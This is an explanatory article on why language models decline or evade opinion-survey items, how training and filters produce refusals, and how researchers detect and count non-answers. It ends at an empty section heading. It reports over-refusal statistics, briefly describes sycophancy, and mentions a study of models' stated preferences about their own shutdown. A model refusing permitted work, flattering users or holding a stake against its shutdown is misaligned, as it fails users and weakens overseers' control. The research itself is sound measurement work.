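# Refusals and non-answers when language models are given opinion and value surveys

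## Surveys put to language models, and the problem of missing answers

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what users type. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models opinion polls, political tests and value questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people, to estimate which opinions and values the replies favour. Much of the interest is practical, because many people now use the models for information and advice, and a consistent lean in the replies could influence users.

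Surveys of people also leave some questions without a usable answer, but the problem is more severe with language models. Models trained to be safe often decline a contested question, state that they have no opinions, or set out both sides without choosing one. A *non-answer* is any response to a survey question that a researcher cannot score as a position on it. The published result is usually an average over the scored answers, so the researcher has to decide what to do about the rest.

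### From a question to a score

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models (one of them counted twice, at two reasoning settings) with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. It used all 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. Survey researchers call a question an *item*, and each of these items has a fixed range of permitted answers. For example, respondents rate their trust in the United Nations from 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust), and say how far they agree, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the government should reduce differences in income.

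The prompt that the researchers sent to each model contained the item, an instruction to answer with a whole number on the scale, and the meaning of the two end points. They used no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation) and left the other settings at their defaults. They sent each item to each model 20 times. Models choose their words partly by chance, so a model can give a different number when asked the same question again, and some models vary far more than others. On average, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 responses to an item differed from its most common answer, compared with about one for Claude Opus 4.6.

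Many replies were a bare number. For the others, the team wrote rules to extract the scale value and checked them by hand on 127 replies, where the rules were right 97.6% of the time. The team then took the most frequent answer over the 20 attempts as the model's answer to the item.

To compare a person with a model, Wightman and colleagues computed for each item

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options.

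If a person gives 3 and the model gives 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven options, their agreement is 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. Averaging over the items gives a score for each person-model pair, and averaging those scores over people gives a score for the model. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed most with the survey's respondents, at 0.746, and GPT-5.5 agreed least, at 0.607. Claude Opus 4.7 also had the highest refusal rate of the ten models.

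Other studies place the model on a scale fixed in advance, without using human responses in the calculation. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, uses weighted sums of the answers to 62 propositions to place respondents on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The simplest method is to average the item scores. With any of these methods, the model's reported "values" are a summary of numbers, so a reply that contains no number has no obvious place in the calculation.

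### Four responses to one item

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built their prompts from up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, a proposition from the Political Compass Test, the list of options, and sometimes an instruction to pick one. One proposition is "The rich are too highly taxed", and the options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The table shows four responses a model might give. The wordings are invented, except for the disclaimer, which is a stock phrase the team saw repeatedly.

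| Kind of response | Example | Score on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | "2) Disagree" | Disagree |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question." | None |
| Opinion disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." | None, unless an answer follows |
| Balanced non-position | "Some people argue that high taxes deter investment. Others argue that the wealthy can afford to pay more." | None |

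A *refusal*, in the narrow sense, is a non-answer in which the model declines to respond to the question. An *opinion disclaimer* may stand alone or come before a clear choice. A *balanced non-position* describes several sides of the issue and endorses none. Replies often combine these. Of 100 non-answers that Röttger and colleagues read, 95 contained a disclaimer, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side without settling on an option, and only 6 were refusals in the narrow sense. Much of the literature nevertheless uses "refusal" for every kind of non-answer.

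A balanced non-position is also different from a middling answer. A model that returns 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 has answered, and its score is 5. The Political Compass Test has no middle option, so a model whose replies fall in the middle cannot record that on the form.

The rate of non-answers depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed ten models 62 propositions with answer options, without telling them that they had to choose one. Three of the four GPT versions and Zephyr, a smaller open model, gave no valid answer to any proposition. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, answered 75.8% of them. For recent models, Wightman and colleagues report refusal rates from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates appear to include other invalid replies. Their prompt explicitly asked for a number, so the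 two sets of figures do not measure a change over time. Newer models do not reliably answer more often than older ones. GPT-5.5 refused less often than GPT-5.2 (4.6% against 12.2%), but Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

When researchers put the same item to a model many times, it may answer on some attempts and not on others. Mistral Medium 3.5, at its high reasoning setting, gave a valid answer on all 20 attempts for only 17 of the 45 question wordings that every model answered at least sometimes; for the other 28, it gave one on only some attempts. Researchers can therefore measure both *willingness to answer*, the probability that a model gives a scorable answer to an item under a stated prompt, and *position*, where a scorable answer falls on the item's scale. Taking the most frequent valid answer gives an estimate of position but discards the information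 about willingness.

### Item nonresponse in human surveys

People also skip survey questions. Rässler, Rubin and Schenker, in *Incomplete Data*, distinguish *unit nonresponse*, where someone provides no data, from *item nonresponse*, where someone answers only some of the items. A model's non-answers resemble item nonresponse.

People usually answer survey questions that have fixed options. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that people on the Center's online panel skip between 1% and 2% of such questions on average, against about 18% of questions they must answer in their own words. Among the open questions, only 3% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic declined to name their choice for the party's 2020 presidential nomination, while 52% of respondents gave no answer when asked what other measures would reduce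 inequality between Black and White Americans. The amount of thought a question demanded predicted skipping better than any other factor Pew examined, and political content made no reliable difference overall.

That kind of effort does not explain well why a model that can write five paragraphs on taxation will not choose between "agree" and "disagree". Still, people and models leave some of the same questions unanswered. In the European Social Survey, the median respondent answered all 47 of the value questions that Wightman and colleagues selected. The two questions people most often left unanswered were where they place themselves between left and right (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). For each of these questions, at least one model did not answer in any of its 20 attempts.

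A skipped survey question does not show why the person skipped it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military uses of AI in nine countries, separated skipping from uncertainty by also letting people tick "cannot assess". Among people who took no position on any of the six military items, skipping was low in every country, between 1.3% and 2.9% of respondents, but "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. The study interprets this as a sign that many people had not yet formed a view, rather than that they were hiding one. That is an inference from which box people ticked, and someone hiding a view could also have ticked "cannot assess". Whether people have a view affects how analysts should treat missing answers. Kroh (2004), in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*, argues that some survey questions do not apply to the person answering, so "I don't know" is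 a valid response with no true score behind it, and an analyst who fills in a number is inventing an answer that the person never had.

### Three kinds of missingness

If a missing answer does exist, the harm to the survey's results depends on why it is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard classification of these reasons in 1976. Let *M* = 1 when an answer is missing, *Y* be the answer itself, and *X* be everything the researcher has observed, such as the item's topic, the model's name and its other answers.

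Answers are *missing completely at random* when P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M* = 1), meaning that neither the answer nor any recorded data affects the chance that the answer is missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. In a survey of a model, an example would be a network fault that deletes a few replies at random. The researcher has fewer data, but the remaining answers are a fair sample of the whole.

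Answers are *missing at random* when P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*M* = 1 | *X*). The name is misleading, because the gaps may follow a strong pattern as long as the observed information accounts for it. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If the surface was recorded, and the failures on each surface are unrelated to weight, comparing weights measured on the same surface corrects the problem. Similarly, a model might decline half of the items on religion and a tenth of those on the economy. If the declined items in each topic do not differ on average from the answered ones, the raw mean gives religion too little weight, and a researcher could correct this by averaging within each topic first.

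The troublesome case is *missing not at random*, where the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, if a scale fails more often with heavy objects, the recorded weights will make the collection look too light. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* also gives the example of a poll in which people with weaker opinions respond less often, which makes the public look more opinionated than it is. Training could, hypothetically, suppress a language model's answer precisely when it would have been extreme.

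The observed data alone cannot show whether answers are missing at random or not at random, because that depends on what the missing answers would have been. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) illustrates how easily the terms are confused. Hung used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that bear on their own treatment, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung could not compute 158 of the 3,000 scores that the design called for. Five of the models lost none, while Hermes lost 30.4% of its scores and Claude 10.4%. Hung concludes from this concentration that the answers are not missing at random.

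Gaps concentrated in particular models can still be missing at random under Rubin's definition if they depend only on which model produced the reply, since the researcher knows that. Hermes lost scores largely because about a third of its replies hit a length limit, which may have had little to do with what it would have answered. Claude declined 18.4% of the scored questions outright. A link between these refusals and the answers it would have given is more plausible, but the loss rate cannot establish one. The concentration does show that the gaps are not missing *completely* at random, so a comparison that ignores them is unsafe.

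### An invented example

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic visible. A questionnaire has 60 items, each scored from 0 to 10. A model answers 40 of them, with a mean of 7. It declines the other 20, all of them on contested subjects. Suppose that, had it answered these, its mean on them would have been 4. The mean over the whole questionnaire would then be

(40 × 7 + 20 × 4) / 60 = 360 / 60 = 6.0.

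A researcher who sees only the replies knows that the model gave 40 answers averaging 7 and left 20 items unanswered, but not that the missing answers would have averaged 4 and brought the overall average to 6.0. If nobody has recorded which items are contested, the answers are missing not at random, because low-scoring items are more likely to go unanswered and the recorded data don't explain why. Recording which items are contested would reclassify the answers as missing at random, but it would help very little. The model declined every contested item, so there are no answers to contested items from which to estimate the missing ones.

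Researchers commonly handle the 20 declined items in one of four ways. They can drop them and average the rest, score each as neutral (5 on this scale), press the model with a firmer instruction or a narrower format until it picks a number, or model its willingness to answer separately from its position. Some studies use one treatment for the main analysis and another as a check. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and then repeats the analysis with each one replaced by the most common response to that item.

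Survey statisticians have a similar list for human data. Rässler and Riphahn (2005), in *Survey Item Nonresponse and its Treatment*, describe deleting the incomplete cases, reweighting the complete ones, filling in the gaps, and building a statistical model of the data. All four work on answers already collected, whereas pressing the respondent for an answer produces new data under new conditions. With a language model, pressing takes almost no effort to try.

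The words "had it answered these" in the example imply that the model had answers to give. Calling the 20 answers missing and treating 6.0 as the figure a good method should recover both depend on that assumption.

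## Why trained models decline to give opinions

In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next word across large collections of text. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that a model fresh from this stage is likely to follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" Most of the reluctance that survey researchers encounter probably arises later, when developers turn this text predictor into an assistant.

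Pre-training can also leave gaps in what a model discusses, because the training text may already reflect censorship. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), cited in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, but not when they wrote in Traditional Chinese.

### From training examples to filters

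After pre-training, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with preferred responses, a step called *instruction tuning*. Timoneda cites research in which a model learned to follow instructions it had never seen from 13,000 of these pairs, or even 1,000. So if some of the pairs answer a contested question with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", the model will probably give the same reply to other contested questions.

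*Preference training* usually comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

Raters can reward neutrality without anyone telling them to. Suppose ten raters rank three answers to the question of whether the rich pay too much tax: "yes", "no" and a balanced answer. Four rank "yes" first and "no" last, four do the reverse, and two put the balanced answer first. Six of the ten then prefer the balanced answer to "yes", and six prefer it to "no". A reward model trained on these rankings would score the balanced answer highest, although eight of the ten raters preferred a definite answer.

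Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user has said. A model that learns to agree with users, a tendency known as *sycophancy*, moves away from neutrality when the user reveals a view, but survey prompts usually don't reveal one.

Some developers directly reward models for withholding opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes *character training*, in which the company rewards responses that come closer to a written list of traits. In one trait, the model is generally happy to offer opinions, but on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration it discusses different perspectives "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Another trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model that had fully learned these traits would not give answers that the Political Compass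 Test could score.

The developer can also add instructions after training. Anthropic includes instructions on political topics in the system prompt for Claude.ai, its chat website, and reports that this can substantially change the responses. Customers who use Claude through the company's programming interface (API) can configure it differently, so surveys of the website and the API may give different refusal rates for the same model. Wightman and colleagues sent no system prompt, so the Claude.ai instructions are unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest refusal rate in their study. A researcher who sends no system prompt to an OpenAI model cannot be sure that there is none. OpenAI says in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, that it may insert system messages that outside developers do not know about.

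Finally, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs can block a question before the model receives it, or change or replace the answer before the user sees it.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

A refusal seldom shows which of these steps produced it. In research by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Either a filter or training could produce that gap, and developers disclose only part of what they do, so an outside tester usually cannot tell which one did.

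Noels and colleagues tried to get further by sorting refusals by their form. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests of the form "Tell me about" a named political figure, in up to six languages, and counted 3.3% as refusals. In their terms, these are *hard censorship*, though they use the word "censorship" without claiming that anyone intended it. They divided the refusals as follows:

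- An *error refusal* is an error message from the service in place of a reply.
- A *canned refusal* is a fixed message. The team identified these by looking for exactly the same refusal text in reply to many different prompts.
- A *generated refusal* is any other refusal. A second language model picked these out by comparing each reply with the person's Wikipedia page.

The team assumes that error refusals and canned refusals come from filters, and that generated refusals come from the model's own training. Error refusals came only from DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. Canned refusals came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and, rarely, from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Every model produced generated refusals. Gemini refused far more often with its default safety filters than with the adjustable ones switched off, which suggests that the filters were responsible. But the study lists a different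 version of Gemini for each condition, so some of the difference may come from the model.

Repeated wording is weak evidence of a filter, because training can also teach a model a stock sentence, such as an opinion disclaimer. Variation between attempts is another clue, because a trained refusal may appear on one attempt and not on the next, while a fixed rule that checks only the question should block every attempt. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered many of Wightman and colleagues' items on some attempts but not others, which fits a trained refusal. However, a filter that checks the reply could produce the same pattern, because the reply also changes between attempts.

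If a developer has released a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, researchers can run the model on their own computers and rule out the provider's filters as the cause of non-answers. Timoneda ran Google's Gemma 4 this way and asked it whether abortion should be legal. It took no position in any of 900 replies. Training very probably explains this, but the result does not show which stage of training is responsible.

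A model can also restrict what it tells the user without refusing. Noels and colleagues call this *soft censorship* and record it when a model leaves out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models include. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out such praise or accusations. The evidence is thin, because the models agreed well enough to allow the comparison for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and the models with the most omissions also wrote shorter replies. Still, an opinion survey would record a restricted reply as an ordinary answer, so a developer may have restricted a model's answers even if the model rarely refuses.

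### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of its firmer requirements. Users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks the person wants to hear it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user who earlier identified as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The approved reply explains the decision and reports what its supporters and critics say.

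OpenAI has also discouraged outright avoidance. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "No topic is off limits" among that version's rules.

The rule about objectivity had what OpenAI calls user-level authority. OpenAI explained in the October 2025 version that a user can override such a rule with an explicit instruction but not with a hint. An instruction to "answer with a whole number" is explicit about the format, but it can be read either as a request to drop neutrality or as a request about format alone. Two models trained on the same rule could reasonably treat it differently.

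Anthropic similarly says that on its own platforms it wants Claude to avoid *unsolicited* political opinions, lean towards balanced information, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. An opinion poll solicits an opinion, so the first wish does not explain why Claude would decline to answer one. The traits that Anthropic rewards in training explain it better. Anthropic's broader written principles, Claude's constitution, place more weight on character and virtue than OpenAI's rules do, according to thezvi.

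These policies favour giving a balanced reply without taking a position, rather than refusing outright. Most of the non-answers that Röttger and colleagues read were similarly balanced. Those replies predate all the documents quoted here, so the documents may partly describe a habit that models already had.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate the content of answers. They require systems to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit extremist content and false information, among other things. Timoneda adds that they bar content that endangers national unity. A developer could comply by having the model refuse sensitive questions or by training it to give acceptable answers. Timoneda contrasts these rules with the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models concern transparency and systemic risk.

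Models do not always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from six developers followed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did better on rules about avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

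### Published refusal rates

In November 2025 Anthropic reported refusal rates of 3% for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5% for its Claude Opus 4.1, 9% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and nearly zero for xAI's Grok 4. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with the two prompts in each pair written from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each reply by estimating the probability that it was a refusal, meaning that the model declined to help with the prompt or answer it. Anthropic counted replies with a probability above 0.5 as refusals.

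Most of these prompts asked for work such as a persuasive essay, a story or an analysis of evidence, and only some asked for the model's opinion. Under Anthropic's definition, a model that responds to an opinion question by describing both sides may well count as having answered.

Timoneda counts that response as a refusal. In his experiment, scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for an answer. Two language models judged the replies and counted a reply as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own. The table shows refusal rates on abortion and on a deliberately trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The conversations in which the user revealed no view before asking are the closest match to an ordinary survey.

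| System | Abortion, no view revealed | Abortion, all conversations | Pizza, no view revealed | Pizza, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 90% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 27% |

Claude and Grok almost never refused in Anthropic's test, yet later versions of both refused most of the time on abortion in Timoneda's test. The model versions and tasks differ, but Timoneda's wider definition of refusal probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic's figures mainly measure how often a model will help with political work, so they are a poor guide to how often it will give a position on a survey item.

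### The costs of answering and of declining

Timoneda attributes the differences between topics to the drawbacks of each kind of response for the developer. If a model answers a contested question directly, critics can quote the answer as the company's view. Because replies vary, even a model that usually answers acceptably will sometimes produce an embarrassing sentence. Agreeing with the user attracts fewer complaints, but different users then get different answers, which may look like manipulation once somebody compares them. Declining avoids both problems but makes the model less useful. OpenAI does weigh such drawbacks, listing protection of the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals in the October 2025 Model Spec.

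On this account, models should decline mostly on contested questions and answer freely when little is at stake or the evidence is settled. Claude and Grok fit this pattern well. When no view was revealed, they nearly always refused to give an opinion on abortion and hardly ever refused on pizza. On climate change, five of the six systems never refused, and Gemma refused 16% of the time.

The other results fit Timoneda's argument less well. DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma usually deflected the pizza question too when the user had revealed no preference, although the judges often disagreed about those replies. Timoneda argues that a partisan answer is riskier for a large developer because more people scrutinise it, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered the abortion question far more often than any other model. He predicts that developers will differ on contested topics but not how most of them will differ,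 so a result like this cannot count against his argument. The experiment also measured only what the systems did, and preference training like that in the example of the ten raters could produce much the same pattern without anyone weighing the risks.

### Change between releases

Developers can repeat instruction tuning and preference training with new examples and rules for each release, without repeating pre-training, so how often a model declines to answer can change quickly. Timoneda cites *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as evidence that updates can change refusal rates. Figures from Wightman and colleagues show that a newer release may refuse more or less often than the one before it.

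Timoneda used the same scripts to ask Grok 3 about abortion in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the opening question and to the first follow-up, and did so more often only after the second follow-up. Grok 4.3 gave some users a position straight away, including 34% of those who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The two releases also differed in which users they answered most readily.

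The comparison relies on a single judge, GPT-5.5, and Timoneda collected the Grok 3 conversations before he registered his plan for the main experiment. The comparison does not show whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 half, because that model is no longer available.

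## Recognising and counting non-answers

To tell whether a new model release declines to answer more often than the old one, researchers have to label both sets of replies the same way. Studies use different labels, and many replies fit more than one.

### Eight kinds of response

The table gives a working classification. The replies are invented answers to the European Social Survey item on whether the government should reduce differences in income. The prompt asks for a number from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly).

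| Class | Example | Position to score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not answer that question." | None |
| Opinion disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." | None |
| Balanced non-position | "Supporters say this reduces poverty. Critics say it weakens the incentive to work." | None |
| Hedge | "It could be a good idea, depending on how the government did it and what it cost." | None |
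| Deflection | "Would you like a summary of recent research on inequality?" | None |
| Disclaimer followed by an answer | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions, but if I had to choose, I'd say 2." | 2 |
| Malformed output | "7" | None |
| Output cut off at the length limit | "Before choosing a number, it helps to separate income from wealth, because" | None |

A *hedge* qualifies a view so heavily that a coder cannot place it on the scale. A *deflection* moves to another subject or task. *Malformed output* looks like an attempt to answer but cannot be scored under the rules.

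Because the classes overlap, coders need to apply them in a fixed order. The safest order starts by checking for an answer. If the reply contains exactly one position on the scale, the coder scores it and records any disclaimer separately. The coder applies the other classes only to replies without a position.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, similarly code replies to harmful requests by whether they carry out the request, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and labels a request for clarification "ambiguous".

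Answers that follow a disclaimer are common enough to need their own label. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness. In 36 of the 297 replies the team scored, the model first stated that it was an AI and then answered. The team recommends reporting such replies as a third category, separate from refusals and ordinary answers.

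Refusals, disclaimers, balanced non-positions, hedges and deflections are evidence of how the model handles the question. The test often causes malformed and cut-off output, for example by setting the length limit too low or by expecting a digit when the model writes "agree". Researchers can check by raising the limit or accepting words as well as digits. If answers then appear, the test was at fault. Otherwise, the model may be unable to follow the format, which is not evidence about its willingness to take a position.

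An error message belongs in neither group, because it comes from the service that runs the model, not from the model itself. Li and colleagues found that a provider's safety filter blocked the request in 2% of their cases.

### Phrase lists and length thresholds

The simplest detector searches each reply for stock phrases. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) lists 14, including "I cannot", "I won't" and "As an AI", and labels a reply a refusal if it contains any of them. The study uses the list only as a secondary check.

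On an opinion survey, this rule would produce both false positives and false negatives. It would count "I cannot agree with this statement" as a refusal, even though that sentence expresses a clear position, and would do the same with a disclaimer followed by an answer. It would miss a non-answer that only reports what supporters and critics say, because such a response contains none of the 14 phrases.

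Other phrase lists have similar problems. *sudoLLM* (2025) rejected phrase matching because a reply to a medical question that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" went on to give advice. Kashif and colleagues' search pattern at first missed 20 refusals because "can't" contained a curly apostrophe. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a list broad enough to include "I don't", and has people review the replies afterwards.

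A length threshold catches short replies that contain none of the listed phrases. Kashif and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of three phrases or was under 50 characters. In their first dataset, the rule flagged 67 of 360 replies, and a hand check confirmed 63 of them. The team applied the rule only to the model's written explanation, not to the accompanying rating, because a valid rating is a single character. A survey that asks for a bare number therefore cannot use a minimum length. A length threshold also does not identify a balanced non-position, which may run to several paragraphs.

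Checking only the replies that a rule flags as refusals reveals just its false alarms. To estimate how many refusals the rule misses, somebody has to read a sample of the replies it did not flag.

### Extracting the answer

A researcher can search for answers instead of refusals and count everything else as a non-answer. For the Political Compass Test, Röttger and colleagues counted a reply as valid if it mentioned exactly one of the four options. This method handles disclaimers well, but it can mistake a mention of an option for an answer, since a refusal such as "I can't say whether I agree" contains the word "agree".

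When Wightman and colleagues checked their rules for extracting a number by hand, the rules were nearly always right. Most of the replies checked were refusals or otherwise invalid, so the result mainly shows that the rules could recognise a non-answer. It is weaker evidence that they can correctly extract a number from a long reply.

Simple matching did much worse in *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The team put 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys to six models and hand-labelled 2,070 replies from five of them with the chosen option or as a refusal. String matching labelled 55% of the test replies correctly. A small language model trained on 1,000 labelled replies was right for 99%, and with only 80 training replies it was right for 96%. Without any examples, the same model was right for 35%. These results suggest that labelling a few dozen replies by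 hand can be worth the effort. However, the training and test replies came from the same five models and the same questions, so the classifier could do worse on a new model with different stock phrases.

Wang and colleagues also tested a method that uses probabilities instead of the written reply. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first *token* (a word or part of a word). The method takes the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", 0.04 to "B", and less to every other option letter. The method records B, although the model would almost certainly have written a refusal.

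For the smallest Llama 2 model, the letter chosen by scoring first tokens differed from the written answer on more than 60% of questions. Refusals explained only part of the gap. A study that scores only first tokens can therefore report an answer to every question even when the model refuses many of them.

### A second model as judge

Many recent studies have another language model label each reply, following written instructions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models answer political prompts freely, then had a second model assign each reply to one of four levels of agreement or to "prefer not to answer". They chose this approach because most political tests force replies onto a fixed scale with no way to decline, which hides non-answers.

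A model judge can recognise a balanced non-position that no phrase list would catch, but it also makes errors of its own. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judge trained to be safe may refuse to assess a sensitive reply. A judge may also favour replies from its own developer. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges while also testing both. He therefore repeated the analysis with each judge's labels alone and reports that his findings held.

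A ready-made refusal classifier takes less compute to run than a large model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, cautions that these classifiers are trained on generic data and may miss refusals specific to a particular application. They can also be politically uneven. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that a popular detector labelled replies about Donald Trump as refusals more often than replies about Joe Biden, so the researchers replaced the names with "A" and "B" before running it.

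Even a small error can distort a low refusal rate. If *r* is the true rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a detector catches every refusal (*s* = 1) and wrongly flags 5% of other replies (*f* = 0.05). A model that refuses 20% of the time will appear to refuse 24% of the time, but one that refuses 2% of the time will appear to refuse 6.9%, more than three times its true rate.

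### Human coding and measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a detector against human labels. The percentage of matching labels can flatter the detector when one label is much more common than the others, so many studies also report *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

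*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the difference between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. Its annotation exercise used 500 pairs of replies, of which about 86% were refusals, 9.6% partial refusals and 3.8% compliant. Two coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.86² + 0.096² + 0.038² ≈ 0.75). The observed agreement was 95.8%, so the corrected agreement is (0.958 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.83, close to the 0.84 the study reports.

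The next table adds results from three more studies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a phrase list and a trained classifier against human labels. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took the majority vote of three automatic detectors. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a model to judge replies in English and five Indian languages.

| Detector | Compared with | Agreement | κ |
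|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Human consensus | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained classifier, same study | Human consensus | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| Vote of three detectors, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Majority of three people | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5, Li and colleagues | Two people's agreed labels | 95.0% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | GPT-6 Luna, a second judge | Not given | 0.88 |
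| GPT-5.5, Timoneda | Claude Opus 4.8, a second judge | 93.9% | 0.89 |

These figures are less reassuring for opinion surveys, because most of them come from safety tests, in which models respond to harmful requests or to harmless ones that look harmful. A typical refusal of a harmful request is easy to recognise. In Li and colleagues' study, the two human coders agreed on whether the model had complied in all 100 replies. Opinion surveys produce more borderline replies. When two members of Röttger's team coded 100 non-answers, they disagreed on 18, and more than half of those disagreements were about whether the reply was a refusal.

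The replies that are hardest to classify in safety tests are also the ones that matter most for opinion surveys. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, annotators disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, gave partial help after a disclaimer, or corrected the question's premise. The study's figures for agreement with the human consensus exclude these disputed replies, because they cover only replies on which the annotators agreed. The detectors in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* made five errors. In each case, they labelled a reply a refusal when people had judged, by two to one, that it was not.

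Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Timoneda also had a person code 700 replies. The kappa between the human and automatic labels was 0.71, lower than the 0.89 between the two judges. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.71 gives partial credit for near misses on his 0-to-10 scale.

Timoneda's main analysis excludes replies on which the judges disagreed. For Claude's replies to strongly conservative users on abortion, this left 139 of 150. Excluding such replies removes the ambiguous ones, so a study that does this should report how many it excluded.

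Agreement can also vary by language. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers checked 320 of the judge's labels in each Indian language. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements. An overall kappa would not have shown the low agreement in Telugu. A difference in refusal rates between Telugu and the other languages could partly reflect the judge's errors.

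### A count of 11,528 replies

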